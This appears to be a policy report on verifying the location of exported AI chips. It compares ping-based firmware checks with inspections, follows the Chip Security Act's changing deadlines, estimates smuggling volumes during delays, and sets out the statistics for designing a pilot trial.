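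A reporting system must then compare each reply with the chip's approved site and pass suspicious cases to an investigator, which requires a registry of chips, owners and locations. Avellar's cost figures cover firmware and landmarks but not the reporting system. This may be the part most likely to run late, because BIS, whose technology is outdated, would handle much of the work. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar expects that even this would not fully close the gap in its resources.

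Updating chips already in use depends on thousands of decisions by their owners and operators. Data-centre operators have to interrupt customers' work to install new firmware, and after two or three resales the chip designer may not know who the operators are. Some older chips may lack a suitable key. Owners who are hiding diverted chips have no reason to install the update, so a sensible target would be to update a set share of the chips whose owners BIS can identify.

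Most of this work can happen at the same time. Suppose engineers spend two months agreeing on a specification, and three teams then start together. The landmark network takes four months, the firmware six and the reporting system nine. The landmarks are ready in month 6 and the firmware in month 8, but BIS can't process reports until month 11, so that is the earliest useful compliance date for new shipments. Hiring more firmware engineers would not make that date earlier. Owners can start updating existing chips in month 8, and if they need a year, they finish in month 20.

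These durations are hypothetical, but some steps do depend on others. Nobody can update old chips before the firmware works, and reports are useless until someone can read them. Requiring new hardware would replace both dates with a much later one, and it would cover only chips made after the redesign, while older chips would stay in use for years.

### What the published estimates assume

The shortest estimate, "as little as six months", comes from IAPS, as reported by Transformer. It is a lower limit and concerns software on chips that already have keys. Avellar's figure of about a year was a condition for inclusion. The paper set out to describe methods that BIS or industry could implement in approximately that time, and the ten it covers include document checks and inspections, so the figure is weak evidence of how long firmware in particular takes.

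Both estimates are for checks aimed at smugglers, some of whom are expected to get through. IAPS expects software checks to deter most adversaries but thinks moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate the results. Avellar argues that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

The critics who objected to the 180-day deadline in the original Chip Security Act of May 2025 cited two to three years for major changes to a chip's architecture. The March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, allows a year and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. The two-to-three-year estimate is therefore a weak objection to the current bill, though it is still a fair warning to anyone who wants stronger protection.

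Stronger protection mainly concerns the chip's key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and then use other equipment to answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A smuggler who relied on extracting keys would have to do so for every chip, since no two share a key. IAPS thinks a central registry would make cheating even harder, enough to make it impractical on a large scale for most non-state adversaries.

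*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each check that the other was obeying a treaty. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. Under that assumption, remote location checks would need newly made chips or a second processor beside each existing one, and probably also better protection against tampering. They conclude that most of the methods they review, for location and for other purposes, need years of research and development.

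Adding a second processor is a possible middle course. Scher and Thiergart describe designs in which a secure processor oversees the AI chip, for example inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If they are right, regulators could enforce even a demanding rule without waiting for a new generation of chips, though owners would have to accept someone else's device inside their servers.

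| Estimate | What it covers | Adversary | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as six months (IAPS, reported by Transformer) | Ping software on existing chips | Smugglers and resellers | Approximate location, which a skilled adversary could falsify |
| About one year (Avellar) | Pings and nine other methods | Smugglers, some well organised | Evasion becomes more expensive |
| Two to three years (critics of the 180-day deadline, reported by Transformer) | Major changes to chip architecture | Not specified | Depends on the design |
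| Less than two years, then retrofitting (Scher and Thiergart) | One design for an added secure processor | Governments | Meant to be strong enough for a treaty between rivals |

An export rule falls between the smuggling cases and the treaty case because traders and shell companies move most of the chips, but the final buyers may include large Chinese companies with excellent engineers. Software checks suit the traders, but a government would be unwise to rely on them against skilled engineers. It could require software first and set a later deadline for stronger hardware in case cheating proves common.

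The longer estimates also apply if a government wants chips to do more than report their position. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* distinguishes oversight, such as detecting that a chip has moved, from enforcement, such as making the chip less useful in a restricted region. An enforcement feature has to withstand an owner who wants to remove it, and a false alarm could shut down an innocent customer's data centre. Representative Bill Foster initially wanted a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a stricter one for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Either requirement would take longer to implement than the six-month or one-year timetable for ping software allows.

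An estimate of six months begins when a company starts work. Nvidia has been working on the monitoring technology since at least 2025, so much of that time may already have passed for its newest chips. A single deadline for the whole industry has to allow the full six months for a competitor that hasn't started.

### Pings compared with inspections

Physical inspections could also meet a location duty, without firmware. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could begin immediately wherever data centres let inspectors in. A government might therefore ask whether it needs the new technology.

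In the October 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). Feldgoise told Tavenner that the rejected methods, which included mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and GPS, all fell short on security, and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

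The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what inspections and pings would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

The direction of this result is plausible. A landmark network costs about the same whether it checks a chip once a year or once an hour, while each inspection requires another trip and covers one site on one day. Running the model through 10 million scenarios shows that its answer doesn't depend on one lucky choice of inputs, but it can't reveal a mistake in the model itself, such as a way of defeating the ping that was left out of every run.

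The comparison also concerns value for money, which is different from the total number of chips found or the quality of the evidence. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up an alert. When a ping goes unanswered, BIS knows only that something may be wrong, and an inspector can then see whether the servers are there.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar, one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. A replica can't sign a number from a landmark server, so an inspector who asked a sample of machines to prove their identity cryptographically would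 be much more likely to notice the substitution than one who read the stickers. Avellar suggests this kind of check as a stronger form of confirmation.

Experts disagree more about mail-in inspections, where a regulator asks an owner to send in specific chips at short notice. Avellar would give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which leaves little time to retrieve any that are in China. The burden on owners looks small, because technicians already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent were replaced each year for this reason. Avellar rates the method as highly effective, but CSET judged it insufficiently secure. Avellar acknowledges that an owner could send a different chip with a copied serial number, so the method depends heavily on whether the receiving staff can spot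 a fake. Staff would also need training and secure storage, so the method would take longer to start than it first appears.

Pings also leave a gap between the factory and the data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older solution, in which employees followed a production run to its destination and accounted for every sealed crate. It calls this method expensive and open to abuse. Commercial shipment tracking could cover part of that journey, and six companies that sell it have written in support of the Chip Security Act, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The companies may be right that the bill would close loopholes, but they could also gain customers from it.

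CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. This is probably the study's most useful advice for a timetable, because the compliance date would not have to wait for the slowest company. A designer without working firmware could pay for inspections in the meantime. Inspections would cost more per diverted chip found, which would give the designer a reason to finish its firmware.

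### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry disputes that the technology is ready for any deadline. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby TechNet and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. The association later called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", three claims that need separate answers.

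The tracking technology is only partly new. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, but he was also promoting a bill. Two sources gave Reuters a better example, saying that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already used something similar to protect the AI chips in its own data centres from theft. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats this account.

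The main evidence against calling the technology "untested" is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, although developers had already demonstrated a basic version of the ping on H100 chips. According to Avellar, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing technology that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips and that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers will be able to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

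A hundred thousand chips is a serious test of whether the software runs, but it is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Fleet Intelligence also began as an optional product, so the customers who installed it had little reason to cheat.

The evidence on "potentially infeasible" is the most contested. In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review about Nvidia's private assurances. According to Newsroom America's summary, he recalled Nvidia's staff reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also says that Nvidia agrees it can implement location verification in software. Neither source is neutral, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes their accounts easier to believe.

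The Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", because chips are inside servers in complicated facilities and following them would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The infrastructure argument looks weak given an estimate that at most 500 servers would be needed. A rule also doesn't need real-time tracking, because a daily or weekly check would reveal that a large shipment had gone missing. The article's stronger point, which rented access also raises, is that a ping gives the same result whether a chip in Singapore serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and better firmware would not change this.

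Whether monitoring is feasible also depends on what the rule requires. The bill as drafted would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as pings, and no one seriously disputes that inspectors can visit a data centre. The association's doubts would carry more weight against a rule that required precise tracking of every chip, using methods a determined owner could not defeat.

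Some of the industry's resistance is commercial. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has replied that they contain no "kill switches" or hidden back doors. A ping requires neither, and it reveals only a chip's approximate distance, not the data it is processing. Foreign customers may still dislike the idea, but their distrust is not an engineering problem, and more development time would not necessarily solve it.

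The method is still "untested" against a building owner who is trying to mislead the server. Alphabet was protecting its own property, the H100 demonstration was an experiment, and the first Fleet Intelligence customers signed up voluntarily. There is also some doubt about who should run the servers, because a chip designer that ran them would be reporting on its own customers. Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government must work in partnership. BIS could start by having independent engineers try to defeat the system while designers finish the firmware, which would meet part of the industry's request for a review without adding to the schedule.

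## Writing the deadlines into law: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips and set deadlines for them in a statute, which a new administration couldn't repeal on its own. Its sponsors have rewritten the timetable several times since May 2025, and the changes show how much a deadline's effect depends on the wording around it.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

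Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Because a bill can wait indefinitely for a full House vote, supporters tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes.

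On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, predicted that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China. China's government objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that week over the war in Iran, and on 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) describes both votes in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

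Support for the chip measures picked up again in the autumn. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish digest of press reports, identifies these requirements as the Chip Security Act.

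Neither account gives the deadlines. The Act was not yet law on 9 December, when the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and both chambers still had to vote. The most detailed guide to its likely timetable is an amendment Huizenga drafted for the defence bill in June, though the negotiators may have changed the dates since.

### How 180 days became a year

The original U.S. House *Chip Security Act* of May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. By the same date, anyone with an export licence would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would have had until the end of the first year to assess stronger mechanisms. If it found any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them within two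 more years.

In July 2025 a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), roughly doubled the first deadline to one year and made the requirement easier to meet. The May bill required chips to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, which suggests something on the chip itself. The July draft required only that a mechanism secure the chips, and it listed audits and company certifications as acceptable, so firms would no longer have needed new firmware to comply.

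The one-year deadline remained in the March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, and in the June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), but other parts of the bill became weaker.

| Version | Location duty begins | Reports of suspected diversion | Stronger mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Within 180 days | Mandatory within 180 days | Assessment within one year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more |
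| July 2025 draft | Within one year | Mandatory within one year | Assessment date unclear in the marked-up text; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more years |
| March 2026 committee text | Within one year | Mandatory under a final rule due within one year | Assessment within two years; Commerce may require them within two more |
| June 2026 amendment | Within one year | Optional in the final rule | Assessment within two years; Commerce may require them within two more |
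| December 2026 defence bill | Tracking required, date not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

One change between March and June probably matters more than the dates. The committee text required a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" that duty. If the rule leaves it out, an exporter could run a working location check, find a chip missing and have no specific duty under the Act to tell anyone.

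The committee text also required location checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce will send to Congress. An administration that disliked monitoring could therefore recommend only modest checks and still meet every deadline.

### What would count as compliance

The June amendment lists three mechanisms that Commerce may accept, and it allows others that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a forbidden destination. The three are periodic on-site audits at the approved site, ping-based location verification, and periodic attestations by a company that it can account for all its chips. An attesting company must normally have its headquarters in the United States, or belong to a company that does, and it must keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation,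 repair and disposal. Commerce may also accept attestations from other entities it considers reliable.

Commerce can vary the mechanism by region and by company. For example, it could accept attestations from a large American cloud provider in Germany and require pings from a newly founded reseller in Malaysia. The rules could therefore be phased in, starting with the cheaper methods where the risk is low.

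Rehman points out that the bill's "periodic" audits could follow a predictable schedule, which would let an owner move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman compares them with nuclear inspections, some of which are random or come at very short notice. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its rule, without Congress having to amend the bill.

The amendment also specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a set area) or any physical change to a chip for location checks. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, chips for uses other than AI data centres, or factories that make chips designed by other companies.

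The largest gap is chips already abroad. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The hypothetical exporter Northmoor would have to secure each new shipment, but the 24,000 chips already running in Malaysia would need no mechanism until someone transferred them. Commerce may keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, and may demand the information needed for it. Rehman would make the record mandatory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty. A mandatory record would also give BIS a list of the chips already abroad before anyone decides what to do about them.

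### The June timetable as calendar dates

The dates below assume that the president signs the defence bill on 31 December 2026 and that the bill contains the June timetable. If the president signs earlier or later, most of the deadlines move by the same number of days.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts assessing mechanisms | Day of enactment | 31 December 2026 |
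| Commerce reports to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and the duty begins | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of enhancements | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce's time to require those enhancements runs out | Two years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

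The July report's recommendations limit what the rule can require. The report must identify the mechanisms that Commerce plans to propose, a plan for introducing them, and any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry a mechanism. Looser controls could give foreign buyers a reason to accept monitoring, but the amendment does not promise them.

Commerce would first assess enhancements no more than a year after the final deadline for the duty. It would examine how easily owners can tamper with the mechanisms, how much large-scale cheating would cost and whether stronger protection would slow the chips or create new security holes. It would repeat the assessment annually for three years, until the end of 2031. On a literal reading, Commerce would have another two years after each assessment to require improvements, so the last period would end in December 2033.

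Commerce could act before any of these deadlines, but its staffing makes that less likely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately, so BIS might spend the first months of the timetable without the extra staff.

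The estimate covers regulations, licence applications, the search for unlicensed exporters, and reports to Congress. It doesn't list visits to foreign data centres or a network of landmark servers, so BIS would spend more if it took on either. The estimate also leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because the office doesn't count conditions on an export licence as a mandate on business.

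### What fits into ninety-five days

If Commerce uses all the time the amendment allows, it will have 95 days between proposing the regulations and issuing the final rule. A 60-day comment period starting on 27 September would end on 26 November 2027. Commerce would then have 35 days, including Christmas, to read the comments, consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, revise the text and complete any White House review.

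BIS's record suggests this is too short. The AI reporting rule was still unfinished 101 days after its comment period closed. A 30-day comment period would leave 65 days this time, which is still tight. The amendment sets no minimum comment period, so Commerce could choose 30 days or fewer, but it must ask hard questions, including how firms should share location data securely and how the rule can work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

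Chip designers could have even less time. The final rule and the duty have the same deadline, and the amendment keeps BIS's section 1762 exemptions, so a rule that Commerce issued on 31 December could apply to shipments that day. If firmware takes at least six months, as IAPS estimates, a designer with nothing in development would have to start by the end of June, a month before the report identifies the mechanisms Commerce intends to propose. Nvidia has a head start with Fleet Intelligence, but a competitor would probably have to rely on audits at first.

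Commerce could avoid much of this time pressure by working faster at the beginning. If it sent the report on day 120 and the proposal on day 180 (29 June 2027), a 60-day comment period would end on 28 August, leaving 125 days for the final text. Designers would also learn what to build three months sooner, but Commerce would have four months for its study instead of seven.

The amendment has no penalty if Commerce misses a deadline. Exporters have no duty until Commerce issues a rule, so if the rule is late, chips continue to leave without checks. Section 1762 exempts export rules from the judicial-review provisions usually used to sue a late agency, so pressure would have to come mainly from Congress. Congress could instead write in a fallback, such as a basic audit duty that starts automatically after a year if no rule exists. The fallback would have to work without detailed regulations,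 so it could require a count of serial numbers but not pings.

### Methods proved after enactment

The mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This wording comes from the May 2025 bill, under which the duty began at most 180 days after enactment. The deadline is now a year, so the required techniques could be a year out of date when the duty begins.

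Basic pings would probably qualify because Nvidia has widely deployed Fleet Intelligence, though a competing designer could argue that the method was not yet feasible on its own products. Tee and Happel's newer method of recognising a chip by its physical quirks is less likely to qualify, because it has worked only in small-scale tests. If a large trial proved it in August 2027, Commerce could not require it in the first rule on a strict reading of the text. The method would have to wait for the assessment of enhancements, which might not be complete until the end of 2028, and Commerce could then take until the end of 2030 to require it.

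Alternatively, the phrase may limit only what Commerce can force on exporters, leaving them free to choose something newer that Commerce considers reliable. The sponsors had a sensible reason for some limit, since firms should not have to promise an invention by a fixed date. But Congress could protect firms nearly as well by having feasibility judged as of the day Commerce publishes its proposal, about nine months later. Commerce could then count what it had learned in the meantime.

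Commerce might not learn much from practice, because the May 2025 bill, the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment do not require a field pilot. The June text requires extensive consultation with companies, security experts and academics, and an analysis of costs, but Commerce could do all of this without testing any chips in a foreign data centre. The first assessment that must examine how mechanisms perform is due a year after the duty begins, so the first year of compliance would in effect be a trial involving every exporter.

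The amendment does not prevent Commerce from running a pilot during the 210 days before its report. On the strict reading, however, Commerce could use the pilot to help choose among methods that were already feasible, but not to add a new one.

### The waiver

Commerce could also waive any requirement of the Act. Under the June amendment, it would first have to consult three other departments and determine that chip security mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rule, and then give congressional committees 30 days' written notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but allowed a waiver only after Commerce had tried extending US controls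 to foreign-made chips.

Congress would receive notice of a waiver but would not have to approve it, and the text sets no expiry date for waivers. If Commerce sent its notice on 1 December 2027, it could waive the location duty on the day the duty was due to begin.

This still gives a monitoring duty more protection than the Affiliates Rule had, since BIS could trade that rule away without showing that it harmed American companies. To trade away the Chip Security Act's checks, Commerce would have to make an economic case and defend it to Congress. A determined administration could probably write one, but the 30 days would give Congress time to object before the checks stopped.

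### The argument over how long to allow

Rehman thinks the timetable is dangerously slow. Rehman expects AI to become a grave danger before some of the bill's deadlines arrive, and a duty that starts in December 2027 might come too late. The wait for stronger mechanisms could be even longer, at about four years in the slowest case. Rehman doubts anyone can still change the dates and instead wants Americans to press Commerce to finish well before them.

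The chip industry asked for the opposite order, with a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The June amendment partly meets that request. Commerce must conduct an assessment lasting up to 210 days, consult companies throughout, and recommend only mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. But Congress would still legislate first, and the final rule would be due within a year whatever the assessment found.

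Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. This is consistent with the account of the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, who said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance. But he didn't say there who asked for the extra six months, and Commerce officials may have wanted them as much as the companies did.

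The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. A year is reasonable for a ping standard, because some designers have not started and Commerce needs time to write and test the standard. A year is hard to justify for audits and attestations, which rely on people and records that already exist. The June amendment sets a single deadline for all of these duties, so audits and attestations can be delayed as long as the ping standard.

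The defence bill adds a reason to hurry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the tracking requirement kept its one-year deadline, 12 of those 18 months could pass before exporters had to check whether Blackwells sold elsewhere had ended up in China.

### What the extra six months could cost

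The smuggling estimates allow a rough calculation of what the longer deadline costs:

chips at stake = chips smuggled per month × extra months × share that monitoring would stop

The move from 180 days to a year added 185 days, or about 6.1 months. The monthly rate in the table comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, which has a median of about 23,000 chips. The low and high cases are the ends of that estimate's interval. The table assumes that smuggling continues at the estimated rate and that monitoring would stop all of it.

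| Period without the duty | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 53,000 | 138,000 | 373,000 |
| One year | 108,000 | 280,000 | 756,000 |
| Cost of the longer deadline | 55,000 | 142,000 | 383,000 |

At the 2025 rate, the median estimate of chips smuggled because of the delay is at most about 142,000. The true number would be lower because no check stops every smuggler. A ping can show that a chip has stopped responding but can't recover it, and most of the benefit would come from deterring later shipments. Some diverted chips would also come from stock that was already abroad and had no mechanism. If monitoring stopped half of all smuggling, the median would fall to 71,000 chips, and if it stopped a fifth, to about 28,000. No one has yet measured what share monitoring would stop.

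The calculation also assumes that a 180-day rule would have worked from its first day. False alarms and corrections might have used up some of the time gained by rushing the rule. Some monitoring will also begin without the Act, through Fleet Intelligence.

The 2025 rate may be a poor guide to 2027. The break-up of several smuggling rings should have lowered it, but Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, and smugglers may stock up before the duty begins. If the monthly rate in 2027 were twice the 2025 rate, the bound would also double.

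Congress or Commerce can use the same arithmetic to judge smaller changes. At the median rate, another 30 days for comments would allow at most about 23,000 more chips to be diverted, and fewer if monitoring would have missed some of them. The delay may be worth it to avoid a mistake in the technical standard that could weaken the checks for years.

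## Designing a pilot that can change the rule

Commerce could fit a short field trial into the 210 days that the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act gives it to report to Congress. The trial would be worth running only if its results could still change the rule, so Commerce would have to decide beforehand what to measure and which results would make it act differently.

### What a pilot has to measure

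CSET's four criteria can help an agency choose a method to try. A pilot then has to measure how that method performs in working data centres. The two most important figures are the false-alarm rate (how often a check fails when the chip is where it should be) and the miss rate (how often a chip is moved and the check doesn't detect it). An agency can lower either rate by letting the other rise. If it allows a longer reply time, fewer correctly located chips fail the check, but a diverted chip can be moved farther before the check fails. The agency should measure both rates with the same settings.

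Data-centre owners will care more about downtime, the computing they lose while technicians install firmware or fix a faulty check. During the pilot, a failed check should not automatically affect a chip. A technical proposal by IAPS would let chips slow down or shut off after failed checks only once engineers have thoroughly validated the system.

The pilot also has to test the security of the reporting channel. According to IAPS, most AI chips can't run the check alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the messages. Someone who controls that processor could try to copy the AI chip's credentials or use them remotely. Owners have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers, which many will dislike. BIS could hire a team to attack the system from both ends throughout the pilot. The team should also try to steal the register of chip locations, which would be useful to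 thieves.

The last two measures, staff hours per alert and cost per chip, determine whether the agency and the firms can afford to run the system at full scale.

### Technical, reporting and enforcement trials

In a technical trial, engineers ping chips at known sites and record the replies. They can measure false alarms, downtime and much of the cost, but they can't learn whether an official would act on an alert, because the engineers already know where every chip is.

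In a reporting trial, firms send real results to the agency, and its staff sort them. BIS's 2024 pilot survey of companies was a small trial of this kind. Such a trial can expose confusing forms and show how long an alert takes to resolve, but it can't show what firms will report when a bad result could lead to a fine.

In an enforcement trial, the agency also sends notices, sets deadlines for an explanation, inspects sites and penalises firms that ignore it. Volunteers would have to accept those penalties by contract, or BIS could attach them to export licences. Even this trial can't measure how many smugglers a general rule would deter. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks could deter some smuggling but that the exact amount is "unknowable".

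### A thousand false alerts a week

Suppose an agency checks a million chips every week, and 0.1 percent of checks fail for innocent reasons such as a repair or a network fault. The agency then receives 1,000 false alerts a week. The usefulness of an alert depends on how many real diversions are mixed in with them:

genuine share = genuine alerts ÷ (genuine alerts + false alerts)

The table assumes that the system notices 80 percent of newly diverted chips and that the agency counts each one once.

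| Chips newly diverted each week | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |

At 50 diversions a week, about 25 of every 26 alerts are false, even though 99.9 percent of honest chips pass each check. Estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to show which row is closest to reality. Many smuggled chips never reach their approved site, so they would never answer a first check. The agency should count those separately from chips that answer for months and then stop.

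If each alert takes two hours to resolve, 1,040 alerts a week require 52 full-time staff. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to add work for ten people. If those ten worked only on alerts, they would have about 23 minutes for each one.

The easiest remedy is to repeat the check. IAPS proposes comparing measurements taken over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. But innocent failures can persist too, since a server that is off for repairs today will often be off tomorrow. If 30 percent of them last until the second check, the agency would still receive 300 false alerts a week, and the share of alerts that are genuine in the middle row would rise only to 12 percent. If innocent failures were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in a million, and the agency would receive about one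 false alert a week. A pilot therefore has to record how long innocent failures last as well as how often they happen.

Some failed checks might never clear up. In the IAPS proposal, landmark servers ping one another to produce a curve that converts delay into a maximum distance. About 95 percent of the measurements fall below the curve. The rest come from servers farther apart than the curve allows, probably because their connections are unusually fast. An honest chip with a similar connection could fail every time the agency repeated the check.

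Following up some alerts by video, as Avellar suggests, would also save staff time, because inspectors would make fewer visits. The agency can save more time by grouping alerts, since a row of servers that goes offline is one incident even if it contains hundreds of chips.

### How many checks, and in how many buildings

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to interpret a trial with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n checks with no failures, the agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it needs 3,000 checks with no failures to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 percent.

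A pilot of the minimum size would reject many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.02 percent, one-fifth of the target, would have a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 checks. The agency would do better to run 10,000 checks and allow up to four failures. With four failures, it could still be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 percent, and a system with a 0.02 percent rate would pass about 95 percent of the time.

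Northmoor, the hypothetical exporter, had 500 chips in its pilot. Twenty weekly checks on each would produce 10,000 results, but these would be far from 10,000 independent checks if all the chips were in one Malaysian building, where they would share an internet connection, a power supply and a maintenance crew. They may all pass because that building has a good connection, and one cut cable could make them all fail.

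Survey researchers have a standard correction for this:

effective sample = number of chips ÷ (1 + (chips per site − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if chips at the same site fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. At a correlation of 0.1, Northmoor's 500 chips in one building give about as much information as 10 independent chips. If Northmoor spread them over 20 sites, with 25 at each, they would give as much as about 147. Checking the same chips every week also adds less information than it seems to, because the results for each chip are correlated from week to week.

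If whole sites pass or fail together, the agency has to apply the rule of three to sites rather than chips. If 20 sites show no problems, the share of problem sites is probably below 15 percent, so the pilot could still miss a fault that affects one site in seven. The agency should therefore favour adding sites over adding chips, and choose sites with different owners, networks and chip models. IAPS warns that some internet providers send domestic traffic through other countries, which makes a nearby chip look distant. A pilot confined to well-connected American data centres would not reveal this problem.

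### Planted diversions and willing volunteers

A pilot might not include any real diversions, so the agency has to stage some. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees US aviation security, faced a harder version of this problem when it tested a new cargo scanner between January 2020 and April 2021. It couldn't send live explosives through working cargo facilities, so it relied on the manufacturer's test kit. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) found that TSA had not confirmed that the kit would detect every way the scanner's performance could decline. TSA officials said a government laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but the laboratory's officials told GAO that they don't certify test kits.

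Moving a chip is safe, so BIS has less need for a substitute. It could secretly move some chips between American data centres and list others at the wrong site in the register. False listings are cheaper but test only the distance measurement. The staff who handle alerts should not know which chips these are. If the system catches all of 60 independent planted diversions, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, BIS would need 300 diversions, all caught. Sixty chips on one truck count as a single diversion, so the moves have to happen at different times and places.

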